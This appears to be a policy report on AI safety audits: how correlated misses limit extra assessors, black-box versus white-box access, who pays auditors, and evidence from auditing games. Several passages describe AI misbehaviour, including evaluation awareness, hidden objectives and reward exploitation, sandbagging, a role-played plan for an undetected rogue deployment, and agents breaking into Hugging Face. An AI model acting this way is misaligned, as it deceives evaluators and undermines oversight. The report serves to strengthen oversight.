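Suppose that assessors share three things, such as a test tool, an AI model that helps score the results and a set of documents from the developer, and that each has an independent 7 per cent chance of hiding a given flaw from everyone. The chance that every assessor misses the flaw is then at least 1 − 0.93³, or about 20 per cent. Replacing one of the three with something different for each assessor lowers that minimum to 13.5 per cent, while adding a hundred assessors who use the same three things would not lower it.

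With a floor of exactly 20 per cent and *q* at 25 per cent, each assessor misses 40 per cent of flaws, and half of those misses come from a common cause. Two assessors together miss 25 per cent and five miss 20.1 per cent. Two assessors with the same 40 per cent miss rate but fully independent misses would together miss only 16 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander's main argument for variety is therefore that one reviewer who is really different can be worth more than any number of similar ones.

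If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults, and their misses are independent, both would miss the same 1 per cent. The researchers estimate that this figure is 4.9 per cent for an auditor that uses a different company's model. They acknowledge that independence is an ideal comparison, because reviewers who share nothing may still find the same flaws difficult.

### Why overlap between two assessors isn't enough

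The worked example and the beta-factor example both give 25 per cent for two assessors, the first because of differences in difficulty and the second because of a common cause. A developer that has only compared assessors in pairs cannot tell which explanation applies, but the number it should engage depends on the answer. If the cause is differences in difficulty, the third assessor avoids a loss of 7.8 and the fourth 5.2, so four are worth engaging. If it is a common cause, the third avoids only 3.75, so the developer should stop at two and spend its money on removing whatever the assessors share.

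A correlation between assessors can't settle the matter either. If ρ is the correlation between the misses of two assessors with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, then:

P(both miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁ × (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂ × (1 − *m*₂))

In both examples ρ is 0.375, but five assessors miss 8.4 per cent of flaws in one and 20.1 per cent in the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this objection to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. In one of their examples, the same data for pairs is consistent with nine assessors missing either 4.6 or 0.9 per cent of flaws. The floor they calculate from a correlation is therefore the highest consistent with the data, and the true floor could be zero. Distinguishing the two explanations requires at least three assessors looking for the same flaws, and even three may not reveal a small floor.

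The *effective number* of assessors has a related problem. Statisticians use it to express how many independent opinions a group of *n* correlated ones is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

The result can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the group. When ρ is 0.375, five assessors are equivalent to exactly two independent ones, and no group is equivalent to more than about 2.7.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is appropriate when people average their verdicts, for example when several experts score how dangerous a model is. It doesn't give the chance that at least one assessor finds a flaw. In the example, two independent assessors would miss 16 per cent of flaws, while the five similar assessors that the formula counts as two would miss either 8.4 or 20.1 per cent, so the effective number understates their value in the first case and overstates it in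 the second. A developer that acts on any valid report should not use the effective number to decide how many assessors to engage.

### Grading how different an auditor is

Ghanem and Al-Bander object to calling an auditor either independent or not. They would grade each audit separately on who controls the auditor (the *principal*), which technical components the auditor shares with the system (the *substrate*), and how hard the *evidence* would be to falsify.

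| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, tools, filters and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different company's model and tools, with at most the same cloud | Signed records that an outside witness can check for changes |
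| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, plus fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from a protected environment that also proves which code was running |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it runs the audited company's own model on that system's self-reported logs. An assessor that is paid by the developer and relies on logs the developer could edit gets at most a 1. Some real arrangements fall between grades. METR, for example, is a separate organisation but takes no payment from the developers it assesses.

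The grades would help a developer see what its assessors share. A developer announcing that three outside organisations had examined a model would inform readers better by also disclosing whether all three had used the same AI model to score their results. But taking the lowest grade as the overall grade loses information. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, one audit with an overall grade of 1 catches more faults in its worst category than another with a grade of 2. They recommend publishing all three grades and treating the overall one as a summary.

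Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical results are weaker support for variety than they look, because they depend on numbers the two chose themselves. In the model, an outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family catches 8.9 per cent of faults in its worst category, while an internal team with different technology and better evidence catches 51.6 per cent, about six times as many. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that 90 per cent of misses come from a common cause when the auditor uses the same model family, and 5 per cent when it has the highest grade for substrate, which made a poor result for the outside firm inevitable.

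They acknowledge that only one of their four beta factors, the 46 per cent for an auditor with a different company's model, comes from measurements, and that those were of AI judges scoring text, not of audits. Using that figure for the highest grade too lowers the internal team's 51.6 per cent to 30.6. They warn readers not to treat any of these percentages as expected detection rates, and they propose measuring the beta factors by planting known faults in AI agents.

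The model also leaves out the skill of human auditors. It represents a human team only by the chance that the team reports what its AI auditor finds. A person who writes jailbreaks by hand shares no model or software filter with the system under attack, so the substrate grade is little help in predicting whether two such people will think of the same attacks. The railway experiment is probably a better guide for them, because it compared what people with different training missed.

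Neither kind of variety helps if the evidence is missing. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an auditor with the top grades for principal and substrate still catches none of the faults that leave no trace in the provider's logs. Better protection against tampering doesn't always solve this, because a signed log can be authentic and still stop halfway through the events it should record. Even five assessors with different methods could not find a flaw in the unrecorded half without access to the missing records.

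## The case for one lead assessor with deep access

One assessor with the missing records might find that flaw. The third view is therefore that a developer should give deeper access before adding assessors. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, at a time when outside testers of the leading models could do little more than send questions and read the answers.

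### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- With *black-box* access, the assessor sends inputs to the system and sees its outputs. This is enough for running test questions and writing jailbreaks.
- *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- *White-box* access opens up the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set in training) and its activations (the values it computes while responding). The assessor can also retrain it.
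- *Outside-the-box* access covers the model's history and surroundings, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

An assessor may need both the model's weights and the developer's documents, since someone with only the weights can't tell whether the developer's tests were sound.

White-box access allows attacks that people rarely think of. A computer can calculate which small change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, make that change and repeat. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a hundred people writing jailbreaks in plain English would probably miss them. Black-box testers can still develop such prompts on a model whose weights are public and then try them on the target. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began that way.

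Deep access can also provide evidence that a flaw is absent, whereas a finite number of queries can only show that one exists. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. An assessor who can only query the model can only collect examples, but one who can see its activations can check whether they represent the user's political leaning. If they don't, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to that leaning. These methods are imperfect, but there is some experimental support for deep access. When Anthropic asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective, the only team that failed was the one without access to the model's weights or training data.

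*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Testing outputs shows how the actual system behaves and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. An assessor who studied the weights and documents but never queried the finished product could easily be wrong about what users will see.

### When one deep assessor is better than several shallow ones

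Suppose each assessor finds three-quarters of the flaws its access can reveal, and assessors miss those flaws independently of one another. The table shows the share of all flaws that go undetected, depending on how many cannot be found with black-box access alone.

| Assessors | 30% of flaws hidden | 10% of flaws hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One black-box | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| Two black-box | 34.4% | 15.6% |
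| Three black-box | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| One with deep access | 25% | 25% |

If 30 per cent of flaws are hidden from black-box testing, no number of black-box assessors can match one assessor with deep access. Two black-box assessors match one with deep access if 20 per cent are hidden, and do better if only 10 per cent are. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a shallow audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more, so two black-box assessors would cost roughly as much as one with deep access.

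Nobody knows the hidden share, and it must vary with the question. It may be small for jailbreaks, and the hidden flaws matter less when the attackers are also outsiders, unless someone steals the weights. It is close to 100 per cent when the question is whether managers followed their own rules for releasing a model.

### Questions that need someone inside

Outside tests look especially weak at detecting scheming. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points to *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, ten assessors running different tests may all report that it behaves well. White-box access at least lets an assessor look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test.

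Apollo Research also wants outsiders to carry out *training-run assessments*, which examine how a model came to behave as it does. They would look at intermediate versions of the model, its training tasks and rewards, records of what it did, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Tests on the finished model can't show whether someone ignored a warning. Apollo Research says such tests could not have caught, for example, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

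Some of METR's work is about what a model could get away with inside the company that built it. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic for one study, pretending to be an evil Claude and working out how to launch a "rogue AI deployment" without getting caught. Whether a model could do this probably depends on who has which permissions, what the monitoring systems record and whether anyone reads the alerts. An outsider could learn almost none of this by querying Claude, even for a year.

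Many of the people who argue for deep access would also carry out the assessments. Apollo intends to assess training runs itself, three of its staff co-wrote Casper's paper, and METR and Apollo staff contributed to Brundage's. Their arguments may still be right, but a developer could reasonably ask an assessor with deep access to record which of its findings a black-box team could also have made.

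### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues turn the argument for depth into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

An AAL-1 (*limited assurance*) assessment typically takes a few weeks to a few months. A single organisation or small team tests one system through a black-box interface, with safety filters switched on and off, and sees a limited number of internal documents. The assessors can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. They take most of what the company tells them on trust.

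AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditors have grey-box access, can remove every safeguard, and interview staff in several departments. They re-run a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditors still have to assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

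An audit at AAL-3, *high assurance*, lasts for years. The auditors have white-box access to every model and can examine any system or decision. They also track the company's use of computing power, which would reveal a major undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company must pay them. A company could still fool them, for example by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4, *very high assurance*, is meant to work even if a well-funded company is determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms-control treaties. AAL-4 includes unannounced inspections, physical tests of hardware and rewards for whistleblowers.

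They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. Those top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

AAL-1 needs only one team, but AAL-3 calls for multiple accredited auditors, and AAL-4 for verification by several teams "with no shared dependencies". So even the fullest statement of the case for depth doesn't recommend relying on a single assessor when the stakes are highest. It differs from the first two views mainly on what a developer should buy first.

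### What a lead auditor gains and risks

No single organisation has all the expertise a deep audit needs. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a *lead auditor*, who brings in specialists as subcontractors, coordinates their work and takes responsibility for the scope, the conclusions and the report.

The main benefit is that one party sees how the parts fit together. Brundage and colleagues warn of *abstraction errors*, in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

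- The auditors examine the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test.
- A model that is safe in a chat window becomes dangerous once other software lets it take a long series of actions.
- The public interface is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not.

Four specialists working separately could each do their own job perfectly and still miss any of these problems, whereas a lead auditor would be responsible for noticing them.

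But the lead can also wrongly dismiss flaws that the specialists find. If two specialists each miss 40 per cent of flaws independently, 16 per cent escape both. If the lead then dismisses one in five of the real flaws they report, about 33 per cent escape, which is only slightly better than the 40 per cent that would escape one specialist reporting directly to the developer. A simple precaution would be to let specialists send their findings to the developer as well, and to record any disagreement with the lead in the report.

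Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility can be diluted in teams drawn from several organisations. They cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings, and suggest that AI auditors might sign theirs too. A signature makes it easier to blame a careless lead, but it doesn't help readers spot an honest mistake.

They also want a large and diverse pool of qualified auditors, partly to encourage different methods and partly to avoid a single point of failure. A large pool would make a bad auditor easier to replace, but a developer that engages only one auditor from it still gets no second opinion.

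### The cost of letting more people in

Deep access takes up far more of the developer's time than black-box testing. An AAL-2 audit involves interviews with people in safety, security, policy and product teams, and with three such audits, the same people would have to answer many of the same questions three times. The shortage of assessors also matters more with deep access, because an embedded team may be unavailable to anyone else for months.

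Outside access also creates security risks for the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose. Google supported the project. The paper recommends, among other principles, giving assessors the least access they need and setting a time limit on it.

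Each additional assessor finds fewer new flaws than the last but adds about as much risk of a leak. In the earlier example with a 40 per cent miss rate, a loss of 100 and a fee of 5, the developer should engage three independent assessors. Suppose each one also brings a 2 per cent chance of a leak that would cost 500. This raises the expected cost of each assessor from 5 to 15, so the developer should stop at two, because a third would reduce the expected loss from missed flaws by only 9.6.

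Casper and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by having assessors work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. They think such measures could reduce the risk to about that posed by the developer's own employees, who may be more likely than assessors to pass on secrets because competitors try to recruit them. If so, a second embedded team of six would add about as much risk as six new hires, and security is a weaker reason for stopping at one team than developers might claim.

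Another safeguard is to show each auditor only part of the company. This conflicts with having a lead auditor, who needs to see across all the parts. That broad access also makes the lead auditor the most valuable target for a thief.

A security failure at Anthropic in 2026 shows how outside access can go wrong. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, a small group of unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos. Anthropic had restricted the model because it was good at exploiting software vulnerabilities. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and used the access from that job to get in. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from data stolen from Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers.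 Mercor's attackers had exploited a compromised open-source tool. The group reportedly used Mythos only for simple tasks such as making websites.

Tom's Hardware does not say that an auditor or red team was involved, so the case is not evidence that assessors are a particular danger. But it shows that a developer's security can depend on its contractors and their suppliers. Since assessors are only some of the outsiders with access, a developer that refuses a second assessor on security grounds should be able to explain why its other contractors are a smaller risk.

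### Who checks the lead assessor

The Frontier Model Forum says that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders can offer independence and fresh perspectives. An assessor who spends a year alongside the safety team will gain some of that knowledge but may lose some of the freshness. The developer's staff explain how things work and suggest which documents to read, and even their most useful help can narrow the assessor's search for flaws. Casper and colleagues want assessors to see the developer's test results so they can focus on what the developer left out. But an assessor who starts from the developer's list of risks may be less likely to think of others.

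Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. Doing this before reading the developer's own tests would also preserve some of their outside perspective.

The developer needs a second assessor to find out what the lead missed, but the second may not need deep access. In the example where 30 per cent of flaws are hidden from outside, one deep assessor misses 25 per cent of all flaws. Adding a black-box team reduces this to about 12 per cent, while adding another deep assessor would reduce it to about 6. The black-box team therefore provides 70 per cent of the benefit of a second deep assessor, probably for much less money and with less risk of a leak. It can also test the product that customers use, which may have changed since the lead examined it.

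However, the black-box team can't check the lead's work on the hidden flaws, which were the reason for engaging a deep assessor. A separate assessor could instead repeat one part of the audit with the same access as the lead. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating audits this way so that an oversight body can inspect their quality. If the second assessor found five flaws in that part and the lead had found only three, the lead would probably have missed flaws elsewhere too. Five flaws would give only a rough estimate of the share the lead misses, but there would be no estimate without the check.

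The second assessor should finish before seeing the lead's findings, and neither the lead nor the developer should choose which part of the work the second assessor repeats. One of the lead's subcontractors would be a poor choice, because the lead decides whether to hire it again.

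## The case for changing who appoints and pays

A developer has the same power over its assessors as a lead assessor has over its subcontractors. If one assessor softens a finding because it wants next year's contract, a second with the same client may well soften it too. This is the main argument for the fourth view, that someone other than the developer should choose and pay the assessors.

A flaw that an assessor finds but leaves out of the report still counts as a miss. Suppose that one flaw in five is so awkward for the developer that no assessor hoping to be hired again will report it, and that assessors independently miss 40 per cent of the rest. Under the beta-factor formula, with the client as the common cause, the chance that *n* assessors all fail to report a flaw is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4^*n*. That is 52 per cent for one assessor, 33 per cent for two and never less than 20 per cent for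 any number. Different methods or deeper access can't lower the 20 per cent, because the assessors have already found those flaws and are withholding them.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and doesn't name the evaluators. But they were worried about access as well as contracts, so the problem could affect even an assessor like METR, which takes no payment from developers.

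### Evidence from other kinds of inspection

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys how other industries arrange their audits, mostly in the United States, and includes ten third-party schemes. In six, among them organic labelling, children's products and company accounts, the audited business chooses and pays a private auditor. In the other four, such as nursing home inspections, a regulator uses public inspectors. None of the ten has a regulator appointing private auditors, which is roughly what many reformers want for AI.

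The evidence Raji and colleagues collected from other industries mostly supports the fourth view. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails their car. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may differ little from a self-audit if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. The strongest study they cite is a randomised experiment in India.

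### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study done with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit, with measurements in three seasons. The plants in the study hired private firms to do the audits and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

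The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them had audits on new terms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits *backchecks*.
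- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked some plants still audited on the old terms, without warning the auditors. The table combines their estimates for all pollutants. The last row shows the smallest share of violations that the auditors could have missed.

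| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Violations that auditors failed to report | at least 65% | at least 14% |

The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditors on the old terms probably missed violations in ways that were far from independent. On those terms, 73 per cent of auditors' readings for airborne particles were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck readings. More auditors on the old terms would probably have produced more such readings. Even if their misses had been independent, and the last row gave the true miss rates, it would have taken five of them to match one auditor on the new terms.

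Plants knew when the auditors were coming but not when the backcheckers were, so some may have run more cleanly on audit days. But emissions vary too much for that to explain why so many audit readings fell just below the limit.

Some firms, including 15 in the second year, were assigned to some plants while being hired directly by others. They reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The bias therefore seems to have come from the contract, and a plant's neighbours would have gained little if it had switched to a firm with different methods.

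Plants on the new terms also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate, so a few extreme readings account for part of it. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to clean up. More honest AI assessments may similarly change little if nobody acts on bad results.

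### Which of the changes worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show what each one did. They do have some weaker evidence about the parts:

- Accuracy pay probably helped. Reported pollution at plants on the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This assumes that nothing else changed at the same moment.
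- Backchecks may have helped. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck reported more accurately at plants on the old terms, though not at those on the new ones.
- Extra income alone doesn't explain the results, because firms working on both terms had the extra money but still reported differently at the two groups of plants.
- Nothing isolates the effect of random assignment or of central payment.

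The researchers argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor will profit from a reputation for leniency even when a fund pays the fee. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checks could take a bribe, and one whose fee doesn't cover the measurements may skip them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for changing the assignment, payment and checking of auditors together, but not for an AI fund that lets developers choose their assessors.

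The old system already had several of the safeguards people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But the regulator hardly used the reports, partly because it didn't believe them. Accreditation and rotation seem to have achieved little when nobody checked the auditors' work.

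AI assessments are harder to check than these audits. An engineer can measure a plant's wastewater again ten days later to see whether the auditor's figure was plausible, but there is no equally simple way to check a report that a model isn't scheming. There is also no evidence that AI assessors invent results on anything like the scale found in Gujarat.

### Joint audits and free-riding

In a *joint audit*, two accounting firms examine the same company and sign one opinion. The company normally pays both, so joint audits offer evidence from another field on whether a second auditor helps when the payer stays the same.

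France has long required joint audits. *Mandated joint audits*, by Biswas, Lont and colleagues, used a large sample of European companies to estimate the effect of requiring them in Britain. French companies paid higher audit fees and had lower audit risk, the risk that auditors approve accounts containing a serious error. The lower risk is encouraging, but France differs from its neighbours in other ways. Denmark abandoned its requirement in 2005, and the European Commission later dropped a proposal for joint audits after considering Denmark's decision and consulting interested parties.

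*Joint audit series, Part 3*, by Mazars, an accounting firm that promotes joint audits, concedes that studies disagree about their effect on quality. It cites a Swedish study in which companies that chose joint audits had higher-quality audits. Companies that volunteer for a second auditor may already be unusually careful, so the study doesn't show how requiring joint audits by law would affect quality.

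A second auditor can make the result worse. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) uses a theoretical model to show that pairing a big firm with a small one can weaken the evidence behind the audit opinion, because one firm may free-ride on the other's work.

A simpler example with two equal firms shows how this can happen. Suppose that a thorough search misses 40 per cent of flaws, a light one misses 70 per cent, and the thorough search costs 11 more. A missed flaw costs the responsible firm 100 in penalties and lost reputation. A firm working alone will search thoroughly, because spending the extra 11 lowers its expected loss from 70 to 40.

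Now suppose two firms sign one opinion and split the penalty. If the other firm searches lightly, a thorough search lowers the chance that both miss the flaw from 49 to 28 per cent. Since each firm pays only half the penalty, this cuts the firm's expected penalty by 10.5, which is less than the extra cost of searching thoroughly. If the other firm searches thoroughly, the cut is only 6. Both firms therefore search lightly, and 49 per cent of flaws escape, compared with 40 per cent when one firm worked alone.

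The remedy is to penalise each firm in full for any flaw it missed, even one that the other firm caught. A thorough search again saves each firm 30, so both will search thoroughly and only 16 per cent of flaws will escape. An AI developer that engages two assessors on one question should therefore ask for separate reports and compare them, since a joint report doesn't show which assessor missed what. The comparison also gives each assessor a reason to work harder, much as backchecks did in Gujarat.

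Free-riding can also arise when one auditor is given too small a share of the work. Forvis Mazars, the firm behind the Mazars series, warns of this risk and of higher costs in its *FAQs on joint audit*.

### Proposals for AI

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and decide who qualified as an assessor. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

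Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute as well, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The money would need to cover computing as well as salaries. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on California Senator Jerry McNerney's website. If a fund paid METR's staff but METR still had to ask OpenAI for the credits, it would remain partly dependent on OpenAI.

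A fund could also pay assessors without choosing them, or an outside body could assign them while the developer pays a fixed fee. For an assessor that already refuses payment, changing who assigns assessors matters more than changing who pays, because assignment determines who gets access next time.

Raji and colleagues also recommend an oversight board that would audit the auditors. Their model is the board the United States created to supervise company auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. One study they cite found that the board's inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. An AI board could repeat a sample of each assessor's tests. If it checked one engagement in five, as in Gujarat, and always recognised a softened report, the penalty would have to be more than five times what the assessor gained by softening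 the report to deter it. Losing accreditation might be a large enough penalty, but a warning letter would not be.

They prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, because there is substantial evidence that licensing reduces the supply of services and little agreement on whether it improves them.

The evidence on rotation is mixed too. When the lead partner on a financial audit changes, corrections to past accounts become more common for two years, which suggests that newcomers find errors. But a long-serving auditor knows the company better. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn the client's business, as they surely would with an AI developer's training systems. IFAC, an international accountancy body, argues in *Joint Audit The Bottom Line* that requiring both joint audits and rotation makes conflicts of interest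 more likely, because each company must deal with more firms and change them more often. AI auditors would face the same difficulty in a much smaller field.

### Scarcity, delay and capture

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same kind of work. AI has a few dozen assessors worldwide, and they specialise. If only two can test a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, random assignment can only choose between those two.

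Assignment can also produce a worse match. Suppose one available team misses 20 per cent of flaws and the other misses 70 per cent. Assigning one at random gives an average miss rate of 45 per cent. That is worse than a developer would get if it wanted to find its flaws and chose the better team, but better than it would get if it wanted a clean report and chose the worse one. The appointing body could avoid the worse match by choosing the more skilled team, but it would need to know which team that was, and nobody currently publishes miss rates.

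Delay is easier to deal with. A developer may give assessors only a few days with a finished model, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, and a committee that started looking for a team that week would find one too late. The committee could instead appoint assessors a year ahead, before the model exists. They would then have time to learn the developer's systems, but also more time to become friendly with its staff.

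The developers may also influence the appointing body. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to convene the fund's founders and provide the first money. Even with a separate nonprofit in charge, large contributors could threaten to leave if it kept appointing assessors they disliked. Compulsory contributions would remove that threat but would require a law. A government body would have different weaknesses, such as political pressure to treat national champions leniently.

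The Gujarat experiment didn't test whether the regulator would have assigned auditors impartially, because the researchers assigned them. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. A single appointing body could also favour one style of testing, which would give every developer's assessors the same blind spots, however independent they are of the developers.

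### What the law requires

Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares it with California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies that train the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire "a third party" every year to audit whether it complies with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk.

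Under the Act, the developer appoints the auditor and may pay it, and only one auditor is required. The Act forbids the developer to make payment depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules would prevent the most blatant arrangement possible in Gujarat, where a plant could pay for a favourable report. They don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year, and the Act doesn't require rotation. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credits would count.

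Unlike most of the work this report describes, the audit also need not include testing a model. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its published safety framework and had adequate internal controls. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act lets the developer decide how many to use.

California has focused on who is qualified to assess AI companies. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework in which a state agency will certify independent verification organisations, according to the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. These organisations must have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Because the SB 813 framework is voluntary, developers can choose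 not to engage any assessor, so it can't require them to engage two.

Governor Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio's description of the task doesn't specifically mention who should appoint the evaluators or how many there should be.

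The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes situations in which developers need independent assessments. Koivula and Tlaie cited it as a sign of growing demand, but wrote in July 2025 that there was still no suitable way to fund the work. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, calls for only one assessor and doesn't settle who appoints that assessor.

The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. In September 2026 one of its supporters was still calling for a committee vote. If it passes, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

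## How far separate assessors find the same flaws

Illinois lets a developer decide how many assessors to use, but few studies have measured how often assessors miss the same flaws. Two teams rarely examine the same AI system for the same flaw, and when they do, they rarely publish findings that a reader can match up. The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from *auditing games*, in which researchers hide a flaw in a model and other people try to find it.

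### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data. Between them, they searched the data, tried unusual prompts and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into features a person may be able to interpret. It also helped to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model may conceal less when it isn't writing as the assistant.

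This is encouraging for anyone who wants to engage several teams, since more than one method led to the same flaw. But we can learn little from it about whether similar teams miss the same flaws. There was only one flaw to find, and the team that missed it had less access than the others because it could only query the model. The miss rate of the other three teams is also very uncertain, since even if each had a 63 per cent chance of missing the flaw, all three would find it about one time in twenty.

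*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that added decoys. A single team of three or four people received five models, two of which were *sandbagging*, or hiding what they could do, on at least one test. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

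With only one team, there was no overlap to measure, and Taylor and colleagues warn that their game was too small to estimate detection rates. But if a second team had fallen for the same three decoys, a developer comparing the two reports might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

### Automated auditors with different tools

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because the players remember the answer, whereas AI agents can start afresh each time. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent audit the model from the four-team game, and it found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When they ran many agents in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

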